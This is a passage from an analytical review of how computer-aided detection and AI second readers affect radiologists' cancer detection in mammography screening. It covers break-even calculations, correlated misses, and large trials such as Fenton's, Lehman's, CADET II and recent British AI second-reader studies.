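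Even the lower threshold left about nine cancers among some 15,500 low-risk examinations, or one in 1,700. Chen and colleagues concluded that radiologists can "likely trust low-risk AI results" in annual screening. But the radiologists in the study never saw those results, so we can't tell how many of the nine women they would still have recalled after seeing a low-risk label.

The best threshold also depends on how readers react to marks and to their absence. Alberdi and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, who used signal detection theory to show that the best setting for a computer working alone is not always the best one for a computer and a person working together.

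### Weighing gains against losses

Suppose the software marks a share *s* of cancers. Compared with unaided reading, readers' sensitivity rises by *g* percentage points on the marked cancers and falls by *l* points on the unmarked ones. Across all cancers, the change in sensitivity is

net change = s × g − (1 − s) × l

Gains and losses cancel out when

s = l / (g + l)

If the software marks a smaller share than this break-even value, readers find fewer cancers with it than without it. The table applies the formula to four experiments.

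| Experiment | Gain on marked targets (points) | Loss on unmarked targets (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew, hard-to-find letters | 16 | 25 | 61% |
| Taplin, 19 radiologists | 0.4 | 7.3 | 95% |
| British ImageChecker trial | 1.6 | 2.3 | 59% |
| Ciatto, 19 radiologists | at most 20 | 15 | at least 43% |

Drew's simulated CAD marked 75% of the targets, so a 16-point gain on marked targets and a 25-point loss on unmarked ones gave a net gain of nearly 6 points (0.75 × 16 − 0.25 × 25). Drew described the result less favourably in AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, saying that the benefit for marked targets was "roughly balanced by the cost of unmarked targets". For the hard-to-find letters, that description fits a comparison of one marked target with one unmarked target better than it fits the whole task, in which marked targets were three times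 as common.

Based on the figures in Patient Care Online, the break-even share for Taplin's radiologists is 95%, which is higher than the share of cancers that CAD marked in CADET II. But it depends heavily on the small gain of 0.4 points. With 19 radiologists, chance could have made the gain 2.4 points instead, which would have lowered the break-even share to 75%.

CAD marked 88% of cancers in CADET II. At that rate, the two figures from the British trial, neither of them statistically significant, imply that CAD raises sensitivity by a net 1.1 percentage points, while Taplin's figures imply that it lowers sensitivity by a net 0.5 points. In a programme that screens 100,000 women, 700 of whom have cancer, using CAD would mean finding eight more cancers by the first estimate and four fewer by the second.

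The published result in Ciatto's row leaves out the losses. The 19 radiologists read the films without CAD, then read them again with it one or two weeks later. The paper reports that they identified the cancer in 190 of 589 readings without CAD and 248 with it, a gain of 9.9 percentage points. In keeping with CAD's intended use, Ciatto and colleagues counted only the extra recalls on cancers that CAD had marked, and assumed that no radiologist had withdrawn an earlier suspicion.

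The radiologists seem to have withdrawn many of their suspicions about cancers that CAD left unmarked. They reported a suspicion in 77 of the 304 readings of these cancers without CAD, but in only 31 with it. Subtracting those 46 lost readings from the 58 gained reduces the benefit from 9.9 percentage points to about 2. This is an upper limit, because the published count also omits suspicions that radiologists withdrew on marked cancers.

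Some of the 77 suspicions may have been lucky guesses. Fifteen of the 16 unmarked cancers showed only minimal signs, which Ciatto and colleagues thought readers had virtually no chance of detecting without hindsight. Without CAD, the radiologists also wanted to recall 17% of the healthy women. With CAD, they reported a suspicion in only 10% of the readings of unmarked cancers, a lower rate than for healthy women without it. This suggests that many radiologists largely limited themselves to places CAD had marked.

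We have no figure for how much Taib's readers gained on marked cancers, so we can only calculate how large the gain would have to be for them to find more cancers overall. If the AI leaves 14% of cancers unmarked, as in Woo's study, and readers lose the 32 points on those cancers that Taib and colleagues measured, the gain on marked cancers must exceed 0.14 × 32 / 0.86, or about 5 points.

A gain of 5 points would be difficult to achieve, because prompts can help only with marked cancers that readers would otherwise miss. In the British trial, readers without CAD missed 14% of the cancers that CAD marked correctly, so prompts would have to prevent more than a third of these misses. However, if missing prompts caused only 11 of the 32 points and a general drop in recalls caused the rest, a gain of about 2 points would be enough.

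The formula includes only cancers. In Ciatto's experiment, CAD also raised the recall rate among healthy women from 16.9% to 23.9%, and a programme would have to weigh those extra recalls against any additional cancers detected.

### From the test set to the clinic

These calculations assume that gains and losses measured in a test set also apply in a clinic. But the size of the loss depends on which unmarked cancers the researchers chose. Taib's readers recalled 71% of the unmarked cancers in their set when reading alone. Ciatto's radiologists suspected only 25% of theirs, so their rate could not have fallen by 32 points.

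In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) propose a way to adjust for such differences. They divide cancers into classes of similar difficulty and estimate three rates for each class: how often the software misses the cancer, how often readers miss it when the software has marked it, and how often they miss it when the software has not. The share of cancers that readers miss in a given class is then

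software's success rate × readers' miss rate when marked + software's miss rate × readers' miss rate when unmarked

The overall miss rate is the average of the rates for each class of cancer, weighted by how common each class is. To predict the miss rate in a clinic, one can keep the trial's rate for each class and change the weights to match how common the classes are there.

Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers of a realistic size.

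| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the clinic | 90% | 10% |
| Software misses the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Readers miss it when marked | 14% | 40% |
| Readers miss it when unmarked | 18% | 90% |

With these numbers, readers miss 14.3% of easy cancers and 60.5% of difficult ones. Overall, they miss 23.5% in the trial and 18.9% in the clinic, even though the readers and software are the same in both. The miss rate for unmarked cancers differs more, at 61% in the trial and 46% in the clinic, because a larger share of the clinic's unmarked cancers are easy ones. Applying the trial's figure to the clinic would overestimate how often readers there miss an unmarked cancer.

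Changing the weights does not account for changes in readers' behaviour, which Strigini and colleagues think may result from experience with the software or from the rarity of cancer in a clinic. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* likewise states that its readers' error-correction rates, measured on a set with a high proportion of cancers, are not estimates for a screening programme.

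Strigini and colleagues also point out that CAD misses so few cancers in ordinary screening that readers may not notice when its miss rate falls, and so may not relax any further when the software improves.

### When readers and software miss the same cancers

Multiplying a reader's miss rate by the software's usually underestimates the share of cancers that both miss. If each misses 14% of cancers, multiplying gives about 2%, which is correct only if their failures are independent. They usually aren't, even when the reader and the software work separately, because some cancers are hard for both to detect.

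Suppose 800 of 1,000 cancers are easy and 200 are difficult, and the reader and the software each miss 5% of the easy ones and half of the difficult ones. Each misses 140 cancers, or 14%. They will both miss 52 cancers, made up of two easy ones (5% of 5% of 800) and 50 difficult ones (half of half of 200). Multiplying the overall miss rates (14% of 14% of 1,000) gives only about 20.

Strigini and colleagues write this as

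chance that both miss = reader's miss rate × software's miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two miss rates rise and fall together from case to case. In the example it is 3.2 percentage points. It would be zero if cancers that were hard for people were no harder than average for the software, and negative if the software did best on the cancers people find hardest.

*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compares AI with radiologists' original mammogram readings for 454 cancers in the opposite breast of women who had already had breast cancer. The radiologists missed 211 and the AI missed 183. 145 cancers were missed by both, compared with about 85 expected if the failures had been independent.

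The overlap between cancers missed by radiologists and by the AI is probably larger here than in ordinary screening, because many of the women also had ultrasound, which found tumours that radiologists had missed on the mammogram. Some of those tumours may not have shown on X-ray at all. The overlap reduces what the software can add, but it limits the harm when the software fails to prompt. Radiologists had found only 38 of the 183 cancers that the AI missed, so the lack of a prompt could have led them to miss at most those 38.

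Readers and software miss some different cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examines 15 cancers that only the AI missed and 11 that only people missed. The AI rated the breast in one of the two densest categories for eight of the 11 cancers that people missed and five of the 15 that it missed itself. Dense tissue explained most of the actionable misses in Woo's study, but in this small sample it seems to have been a greater problem for people than for the AI. Software that detects cancers well in dense breasts could therefore help readers even if it were worse than they are at other things.

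The software's failures add more to readers' misses when they fall on the cancers where readers most need prompts. For each class of cancer, Strigini and colleagues subtract readers' miss rate on marked cancers from their miss rate on unmarked ones. In their example, the difference is 4 percentage points for easy cancers and 50 for difficult ones, which the software also fails to mark more often. Calculating the effect for each class separately suggests that the software's failures add 2.3 points to readers' overall miss rate. Multiplying the clinic's average software miss rate (10.4%) by the average difference (8.6 points) gives only 0.9 points, because the averages ignore that the software and readers have trouble with the same cancers.

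A large difference doesn't prove that prompts affect readers, though. Within a class, readers and software may both tend to find the easier cancers and miss the harder ones. Readers would then find a much larger share of the marked cancers than of the unmarked ones, even if they ignored every prompt.

If the differences in the example do reflect the effect of prompts, a developer would help readers more by improving the software's detection of difficult cancers than of easy ones. Cutting the software's miss rate on easy cancers to a tenth of its current value would lower its overall miss rate in the clinic from 10.4% to 4.7%, but readers' miss rate would fall only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same proportional cut on difficult cancers would lower the software's overall miss rate less, to 6.7%, but readers' miss rate would fall to 17.1%.

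## What large evaluations of computer-aided detection found

The calculations based on test sets suggest that CAD changes a screening programme's sensitivity by about one percentage point, up or down. Researchers have also looked for the effect directly, by counting the cancers radiologists find in ordinary screening with and without the software. Their studies range from about 13,000 women to more than 1.6 million mammograms. Several early studies favoured CAD but most of the largest did not, partly because the studies made different comparisons.

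### Ways to compare reading with and without CAD

In a sequential study, the radiologist reads the mammogram, records a decision, then looks at the prompts and may revise it. Researchers credit CAD with the cancers that the radiologist recalled only after seeing the prompts. Every mammogram serves as its own control, so differences between women or between readers can't distort the result.

If the researchers count only added recalls, measured sensitivity can't fall. They also treat the radiologist's first decision as the one he or she would have made without the software. This overstates CAD's benefit if radiologists search less when they expect prompts, as Du-Crow's volunteers did.

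The alternative is to compare readings with CAD to separate readings by people who expect no prompts. Researchers can compare a clinic before and after it bought the software, compare clinics that have it with clinics that don't, or randomly assign mammograms to each kind of reading. All three designs can show harm, but without random assignment, something other than the software may cause the difference.

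The time since a woman's last mammogram shows how large such a distortion could be. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues collected data on American screening from 1998 to 2002. Radiologists recalled 77% of cancers in women whose last mammogram was 9 to 15 months earlier, and 88% in women whose last was at least 21 months earlier, presumably because the tumours had longer to grow. If a clinic moved from screening every two years to every year when it bought CAD, its sensitivity would probably fall even if the software had no effect.

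### Sequential studies

In 2001, Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey published an influential sequential study of 12,860 women at a community breast centre. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) cite it in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* as one source for the most optimistic view of computer-aided detection, that it raises sensitivity by 20%.

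Marilyn Morton and colleagues found a smaller gain in *Screening mammograms*, their evaluation of 21,349 mammograms. Before seeing the prompts, the radiologists recalled 2,101 women, of whom 105 had cancer. The prompts led them to recall another 199 women and order 21 more biopsies, which revealed eight more cancers, an increase of 7.6%. About one in 25 of the additional women recalled had cancer, not much worse than the one in 20 among those recalled originally.

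If the radiologists read as carefully as they would have without the software, eight women benefited. But suppose they would have found all eight tumours themselves had they not been expecting help. CAD marked 76% of the cancers in the study. If it also marked 76% of the cancers that radiologists missed at first because they expected help, they would have missed another two or three that it did not mark. Those would not appear in the results, because the study counted only cancers that the radiologists found, with or without prompts. The true effect could therefore lie anywhere between eight more cancers detected and two or three fewer, or fewer still if the software is worse at marking tumours that people overlook.

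Prompts often don't change readers' decisions. Elodia Cole and colleagues (2014) tested readers on mammograms from DMIST, a large American trial of digital mammography. Yee reports in *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* that CAD had no significant effect on the radiologists' performance and didn't change their diagnostic decisions. Few readers became more sensitive, although they had room to improve. In Morton's study, after seeing the prompts, radiologists recalled only about 1% of the women they had initially decided not to recall.

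A reader who hardly ever changes a decision after seeing the prompts gets little benefit from them, but could still be harmed if expecting the prompts makes the first look less careful. A before-and-after comparison within one reading can't detect that harm, so it can support only part of the conclusion that Lehman and colleagues attribute to Cole's group, that CAD was neither beneficial nor detrimental.

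### Before and after a clinic buys the software

David Gur and colleagues (2004) compared the same group of radiologists' results on about 115,000 mammograms read before and after their practice introduced CAD. In both periods, the radiologists found about 3.5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms and recalled about 11.4% of women.

Matthew Gromet of Charlotte Radiology in North Carolina reviewed 231,221 mammograms and reached a more favourable conclusion, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (2008). He compared single reading with CAD, single reading without it, and double reading. Like Gur, he used older readings for comparison, so changes in staff, equipment or the women screened could have affected either result.

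Fenton's group published the best-known evaluation in 2007. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which started using the ImageChecker during the study. The table shows the results at those seven.

| Measure | Before CAD | With CAD | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 | |
| Women with cancer | 438 | 156 | |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | No (p = 0.32) |
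| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | Yes |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | Yes |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | Yes |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | No (p = 0.90) |

With CAD, radiologists recalled about 31 more women and ordered about three more biopsies per 1,000 women screened. Fenton and colleagues estimated that finding one additional cancer with CAD meant recalling about 157 women and performing 15 biopsies. The results were similar when they excluded the first three months of CAD use at each facility, so the pattern lasted beyond that initial period.

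These radiologists recalled more women when they had CAD, whereas the London readers recalled fewer women of every kind. The radiologists seem to have lowered their threshold for recall, with little change in how well they could tell cancers from normal cases. We calculate that d′, a rough measure of that ability, was 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 with it.

Fenton and colleagues went further and concluded that CAD reduced accuracy. Across all 43 facilities, the area under the curve was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it (p = 0.005). But 36 of those facilities never used CAD, and they had more experienced radiologists and older patients with denser breasts. The researchers adjusted for these differences but acknowledged that an unmeasured factor could explain the result. Comparing the other seven facilities before and after they adopted CAD is cleaner, because the same clinics served similar women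 throughout. In those facilities, false alarms increased but discrimination did not clearly change.

Only 156 women with cancer had their mammograms read with CAD, so the study could have missed a sizeable gain or loss in sensitivity. Fenton and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, to settle the question.

*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), a larger study by the same researchers, covers more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women. Of the 90 facilities, 25 had adopted CAD. The Hospitalist's *Benefit of Second "Pair of Eyes" Small* reports the study's odds ratios as 0.87 for specificity and 1.06 for sensitivity, where 1 means no difference. Only the effect on specificity was significant.

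In the 2007 study, the adjusted ratios were 0.68 for specificity and 1.46 for sensitivity. At a clinic with a specificity of 90%, a ratio of 0.68 would lower it to 86%, and a ratio of 0.87 would lower it to just under 89%. With more data, both the extra false alarms and the possible gain in sensitivity shrank.

### Digital mammograms and the same radiologists

American clinics adopted CAD without waiting for these results. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. Radiologists had used CAD on less than 5% of the country's screening mammograms in 2001, but by 2008 they used it on 74% of those that Medicare covered. Defenders of CAD could object that Fenton's studies covered film mammograms and radiologists who were still learning to use the software.

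Lehman and colleagues answered both objections with 625,625 digital mammograms taken from 2003 to 2009 in 323,973 women at 66 facilities. The 271 radiologists who read the mammograms used CAD for about four fifths of them. Cancer registries identified 3,159 cancers diagnosed within a year of the mammogram and before the next screen. To allow for a learning period, they repeated the analysis without each radiologist's first year of CAD use and found no differences.

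The table gives their main results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. It separates invasive cancers from ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts.

| Measure | Without CAD | With CAD | Odds ratio (with CAD against without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 87.3% (84.5–89.7) | 85.3% (83.6–86.9) | 0.81 (0.60–1.10) |
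| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.4% (90.6–92.0) | 91.6% (91.0–92.2) | 1.02 (0.94–1.11) |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 3.05 (2.7–3.5) | 2.91 (2.7–3.1) | 0.92 (0.77–1.08) |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 0.95 (0.7–1.2) | 1.19 (1.0–1.3) | 1.39 (1.03–1.87) |
| Sensitivity, radiologists who read both ways | 89.6% (86.0–93.1) | 83.3% (81.0–85.6) | 0.53 (0.29–0.97) |
| Specificity, radiologists who read both ways | 89.6% (88.6–91.1) | 90.7% (89.8–91.7) | 1.02 (0.99–1.05) |

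Across all radiologists, CAD improved neither sensitivity nor specificity. At a baseline sensitivity of 87.3%, the confidence interval for the odds ratio corresponds to a change in sensitivity ranging from a loss of about seven percentage points to a gain of one. This range excludes the large benefit that early supporters hoped for, but includes both the small gain and the small loss that the test-set calculations predicted.

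The most worrying result is that sensitivity was 6.3 percentage points lower with CAD among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with it and some without, a statistically significant difference. Comparing each radiologist with themselves removes differences in skill between radiologists who use CAD and those who don't.

The radiologists in this subgroup read 337,572 mammograms with CAD and only 45,990 without it. If cancer was as common among those 45,990 as in the rest of the study, there were about 230 cancers among them, and the 6.3-point difference in sensitivity amounts to about 15 cancers. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.29, which corresponds to a loss of 18 points with CAD, to 0.97, a loss of a fraction of a point. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

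A stricter threshold for recall explains little of the drop in sensitivity from 89.6% without CAD to 83.3% with it. Specificity was about one percentage point higher with CAD, so these radiologists were slightly less willing to recall. In the simple two-curve model from signal detection theory, that shift would lower sensitivity only to about 88.4%.

Differences between workplaces could explain more. According to Lehman and colleagues, these radiologists used CAD at some sites and worked without it at others, and the sites may have served different women. In the whole study, 73% of mammograms read with CAD came from women who had been screened about a year earlier, compared with 58% of those read without it. Fenton's data show that sensitivity is lower in women screened that recently. The analysis of the 107 radiologists adjusted for this, and for age and race or ethnicity, but the paper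 doesn't list breast density, the year or the site among the adjustments. Density would have been hard to include because it was missing for 40% of the mammograms read without CAD. Lehman and colleagues also mention that clinics may have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms.

Lehman and colleagues point to missing prompts as a possible cause, citing Taplin's finding that radiologists were less likely to act on visible lesions that CAD had left unmarked. But for missing prompts alone to lower overall sensitivity by 6.3 points, they would have to greatly reduce sensitivity for the unmarked cancers. If CAD left 12% of cancers unmarked, as in CADET II, sensitivity for those cancers would have to fall by 52 points, even with no gain on the marked ones. If it left 24% unmarked, as in Morton's study, sensitivity for them would have to fall by 26 points. The measured loss was 7 points in Taplin's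 study, 25 in the London experiment and 32 in Taib's.

The share of unmarked cancers may have been higher than 24%, because Lehman's count includes interval cancers, which software marks less often. But radiologists working without the software also miss most interval cancers, so missing prompts can't reduce detection of them by much. The 6.3-point difference probably reflects something besides missing prompts, such as differences between sites, chance, or radiologists searching less carefully, so that they also missed marked tumours and then dismissed the prompts.

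### One reader with CAD against two without

CADET II had an advantage over the American studies because it randomised how each woman's mammogram was read. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), the main report of the trial, states that Fiona Gilbert's group assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, to a single reader with CAD, or to both. Most of them, 28,723 women, received both. The two small groups were presumably included to stop readers from assuming that someone else would always check the same mammogram.

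In the large group, double reading detected 199 of 227 cancers and the single reader with CAD detected 198. The single readers recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for double reading, or about five more per 1,000 women.

Both detection rates, of about 87%, are too high because the 227 cancers counted were only those that at least one method had found. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) quotes the researchers' explanation that data on interval cancers were not yet complete. Including tumours that both methods missed would lower the two rates equally and leave the difference between them unchanged.

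The trial tested whether software can replace the second reader, a question that matters in Britain. No group had a single reader without CAD, so the trial doesn't directly show whether CAD helps a radiologist who already works alone, which is the question in the United States. AuntMinnie reports that double reading increases cancer detection by 4% to 14%, which allows an indirect estimate. If that held in CADET II, one unaided reader would have found between 175 and 191 of the cancers, and CAD would have added between 7 and 23.

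That is a better result than in any of the large American comparisons, though it relies on other studies for its key number. The readers may also have been unusually attentive because they knew the trial was comparing them with a pair of colleagues. The benefit might also depend on who uses the software. AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers* describes an analysis by Matthew Wallis of Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, in which less experienced readers found more cancers when reading alone with CAD than in double reading. The difference was not significant, and they also recalled more women.

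An earlier British study shows why random assignment was worthwhile. In the study, described in Ridley (2006), *CAD boosts single reading of mammograms*, eight radiologists used CAD to reread mammograms from the 1996 screening round that Gilbert's group also used in its study of prompt size. They detected 49.1% of the cancers and recalled 8.6% of the women, compared with 42.6% and 6.5% for the original double reading. But they knew that the set contained extra cancers and that their decisions would not affect any patient, while the original readers were doing their ordinary work. In CADET II, where both kinds of reading took place during real screening, single reading with CAD had no advantage in detection.

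Lehman and colleagues cite a 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies in which CAD significantly increased recalls without significantly improving cancer detection. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, searched 1,049 abstracts for studies that made the same comparison as CADET II, and judged the evidence insufficient to answer their question.

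### False prompts and a shift towards early cancers

False prompts are the most obvious reason for the extra recalls in Fenton's studies. They explain the missing benefit in Lehman's study less convincingly, because radiologists there recalled 8.7% of women with CAD and 9.1% without it. By then, radiologists may have become better at dismissing prompts. If they dismissed correct prompts along with false ones, CAD would produce neither extra recalls nor a benefit, which matches Lehman's data. However, neither research group's results changed when it excluded the first months or year of CAD use, so there is no direct evidence of such learning.

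The prompts affected which cancers radiologists found. With CAD, radiologists in Lehman's study found about a quarter more DCIS per 1,000 mammograms and slightly fewer invasive cancers. At the seven facilities in Fenton's 2007 study, the detection rate for DCIS rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 after they adopted CAD, while the rate for invasive cancers fell from 2.98 to 2.63.

This pattern would appear if readers found more of the cancers that CAD marks and missed more of those it doesn't. DCIS often shows up as calcifications, and CAD marks nearly all of those. It fails to mark more of the masses and distortions, which are more often invasive. Finding more DCIS and fewer invasive cancers could leave patients worse off even if the total is unchanged, because DCIS grows slowly and some of it would never have caused harm, while a missed invasive cancer can spread.

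The evidence that computer-aided detection finds more DCIS is stronger than the evidence that it finds fewer invasive cancers. The rise in DCIS was significant in Lehman's study, but the drop in invasive cancers was not significant in either study (p = 0.30 and 0.32).

### Correct prompts that readers dismissed

To gain anything from CAD, a reader has to pick out the few prompts that mark overlooked cancers from among thousands of false ones. Even in the most optimistic case Lehman and colleagues consider, there is only one overlooked cancer per 1,000 women.

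CADET II shows how often readers dismissed correct prompts. The researchers knew where the prompts had fallen for 201 of the cancers. AuntMinnie reports that the single readers recalled 160 women whose cancers CAD had correctly marked and dismissed correct prompts for 16 others, or about one in eleven. A separate AuntMinnie report on the same analysis gives the proportion as 12%. Had the readers acted on all 16 prompts, they would have found 214 of the 227 cancers, well more than the double readers found.

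Readers ignored correct prompts for 12 of 31 subtle lesions, but for only four of the more obvious ones. By lesion type, they ignored correct prompts for four of seven distortions, compared with six of 117 masses. CAD is worst at marking distortions, so readers may distrust it even when it marks one correctly. The researchers found no sign that breast density, lesion size or the number of prompts affected these decisions. Gilbert said that readers "seem to behave inconsistently in a small proportion of cases".

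Ignored prompts can explain why CAD helps so little, but not why anyone would do worse with it, because a reader who ignores every prompt and reads as carefully as before performs exactly as well as an unaided reader.

### Looking for the cost of missing prompts

Radiologists could miss more cancers when CAD fails to mark them, but the effect would be hard to detect across a whole screening programme. In Lehman's study, doctors diagnosed about five cancers per 1,000 mammograms. If CAD left 12% to 24% of those cancers unmarked, and radiologists' sensitivity for the unmarked ones fell by 7.3 percentage points, as it did in Taplin's study, they would miss between four and nine extra cancers per 100,000 mammograms.

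The radiologists in Lehman's study found 558 cancers in the 129,807 mammograms they read without CAD. A loss as large as the one in Taplin's study would lower that number by 6 to 11, and chance alone could easily change it by more than 20. A loss of 32 points, as in Taib's experiment, would lower it by 25 to 50, which might have been noticeable unless gains on marked cancers made up for it.

Separating the gains from the losses requires knowing which cancers the software marked, and most of the large datasets don't contain this information. Fenton and colleagues recorded whether a facility used CAD in a given month, but not whether the radiologist used it on a particular mammogram. Lehman and colleagues knew which mammograms radiologists had read with CAD, but their analysis doesn't include where the marks fell. Neither group could check whether the cancers radiologists missed were the ones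 the software had left unmarked.

The CADET II researchers had the prompts for most of the cancers and two sets of decisions on the same mammograms, so they could compare detection with and without a correct prompt. Double reading caught 29 cancers that the single reader with CAD missed, and 68% of these had a correct prompt. The single reader with CAD caught 28 that double reading missed, and 84% of these had a correct prompt. These percentages imply that, among cancers without a correct prompt, about nine were caught only by double reading and four or five only by the reader with CAD. Among correctly prompted cancers, the reader with CAD was slightly ahead, by about 24 to 20.

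Gilbert found it "quite reassuring" that the readers with CAD had recalled some women whose cancers CAD had not marked. But they did worse than the double readers on these unmarked cancers, where we would expect missing prompts to do harm. The difference is only four or five cancers, which could be chance. It could also arise without any harm from CAD, because a second person gives another chance to notice an unmarked tumour. Comparing the reader with CAD to one unaided reader on the same mammograms would have removed that ambiguity.

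## AI as an independent second reader

The readers in CADET II could see the software's prompts, so a missing prompt could affect their decisions. A deep-learning system that scores the whole examination can instead work as an independent reader. A person reads the mammogram without seeing the AI's output (a "blinded" reader), the AI reads it separately, and the clinic combines the two results. At this stage, the person can't take a missing prompt as reassurance, because the screen shows no prompts.

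In countries with double reading, the AI usually replaces the second human reader, who might have found cancers that the first overlooked. If the AI misses a cancer, only one person is left to catch it. In a few designs, the AI instead checks mammograms that two people have already read, so both have had a chance to find any cancer it misses.

Some designs let the second reader see the first result. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tests an arrangement in which the AI reads first and the second reader knows whether the first result came from the AI or a colleague.

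### The path of a cancer the AI misses

When AI replaces one of two human readers, the AI and the remaining blinded reader may both miss a cancer. Their results then agree, so the woman returns to routine screening without anyone else looking at her mammogram.

If the AI misses a cancer but the human reader recalls the woman, the case goes to arbitration. Some British centres arbitrate only disagreements, so a cancer that two human readers both recall goes straight to further tests. When the AI replaces one of those readers and misses the cancer, the arbitrators must first uphold the recall, even if every human reader would have recalled the woman. Other centres arbitrate all recalls, so the AI adds no extra step there, but the arbitrators have one human reader's recall to consider where they might have had two.

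The arbitrators usually know what the AI concluded. A missing prompt can therefore still sway the decision, only later and with different people.

If a clinic adds the AI but keeps both human readers, two people still read the mammogram when the AI misses a cancer. The AI's output matters only if it flags something they passed as normal.

Blinding hides the AI's output from readers, but they still know the AI will read the mammogram. Du-Crow's volunteers searched less of the image when they expected help, and readers who count on the AI to catch what they overlook might do the same.

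### An example with 100 missed cancers

The experiment by Taib and colleagues gives rough numbers for these arrangements. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader recalled 71% when reading alone and 39% with the AI's output on the screen.

Out of 100 cancers that the AI misses, one blinded reader recalls 71 and misses 29. If a second person misses the same share of those 29, about 8 remain, and the pair recalls 92. Replacing the second person with an AI whose output is hidden from the first reader lowers the number to 71, because the AI adds nothing on cancers it misses. Showing the AI's output to the remaining reader lowers it further, to 39. Hiding the output avoids that second drop, but only another human reading can recover the 21 cancers lost by replacing the second person.

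The figure of 92 is too optimistic, because tumours that one reader misses tend to be harder for the next reader to find. In the worst case, all 29 are invisible and a second person finds none of them.

Actual readers fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a study of British screening, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) based their planning on earlier observations and assumed that two human readers give the same answer on 84.5% of cancers. Two readers who each recall 71% of cancers would then disagree on 15.5%, and each alone would recall half of those. The second reader would add about 8 percentage points, so the pair would recall 79%.

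The table applies both assumptions to the cancers the AI misses. A cancer counts as recalled if at least one person recalls it, before any arbitration.

| Who reads the mammogram | Readers' misses independent | Readers agree on 84.5% of cancers |
|---|---|---|
| One person who sees the AI's output | 39% | 39% |
| Two people who both see it | 63% | 47% |
| One person who doesn't see it | 71% | 71% |
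| Two people who don't see it | 92% | 79% |

The 84.5% figure is probably too high for cancers that the AI misses. Readers agree easily on obvious tumours and on those that have barely begun to show, and obvious tumours should be less common among those the AI misses. The second person therefore probably adds between 8 and 21 points.

By these numbers, one blinded reader finds more of the cancers the AI misses than two readers who both see its output. But the estimate from the normal cases in Taib's study suggested that missing prompts caused only 11 of the 32 percentage points its readers lost. If so, a reader who sees the output would recall 60% of the cancers the AI misses, and two such readers would recall between 68% and 84%. Either arrangement could therefore find more of them.

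The 71% and the 39% come from a test set in which two thirds of the women had cancer, and the 92% is calculated from the 71%. In a clinic, where cancer is rare, a blinded reader would probably find less than 71% of the same tumours, so the 92% for a pair would drop too. The 39% could rise or fall, because readers in a clinic have more reason to trust the AI but would also have a lower unaided rate to fall from. We can't judge from 14 cancers in a test set how visible the AI's misses are in general.

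### Google's system in British screening

Two studies published together in March 2026 examined Google's mammography AI as a replacement for the second reader. The first, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), tested the system on 115,973 old mammograms from five British screening services. It counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including interval cancers and those found at the next screen. By this strict count, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%).

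The researchers then replaced the second reader's recorded decision with the AI's. Before any arbitration, the first reader and the AI together flagged 231 cancers that the two human readers had not, but missed 40 that only the second reader had flagged, or about one for every 2,900 women screened. Of those 40 cancers, 35 were invasive or high-grade.

The human second readers were not fully independent either. At four of the five services, they could see the first reader's decision, which may have made them less likely to add recalls. Two readers blinded to each other's decisions might have flagged more cancers than these pairs did, so the 40 could understate how many detections a service loses by using AI as the second reader.

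A flag helps a woman only if the arbitrators agree with it, so the benefit of gaining 231 for a loss of 40 depends on their decisions. Warren's study tested whether they would agree. It included 45,602 women from two London screening centres, one that arbitrates only disagreements and one that arbitrates all recalls. Working in pairs, 22 experienced readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. They looked at the current and previous mammograms first, then saw either the written opinions of two human readers or one human opinion together with the AI's boxes.

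The numbers of cancers below follow from the percentages that Warren and colleagues give.

| When the cancer was diagnosed | Total | Two people: flagged | Two people: after arbitration | Person and AI: flagged | Person and AI: after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screens | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

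After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI as second reader and 48.0% with two human readers. Specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% without it. These results met the study's standard that the AI arm be no more than five percentage points worse. After allowing for mammograms the AI could not process, the AI arm needed 46% fewer human readings, but it needed more arbitration. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the share of women whose cases went to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4%.

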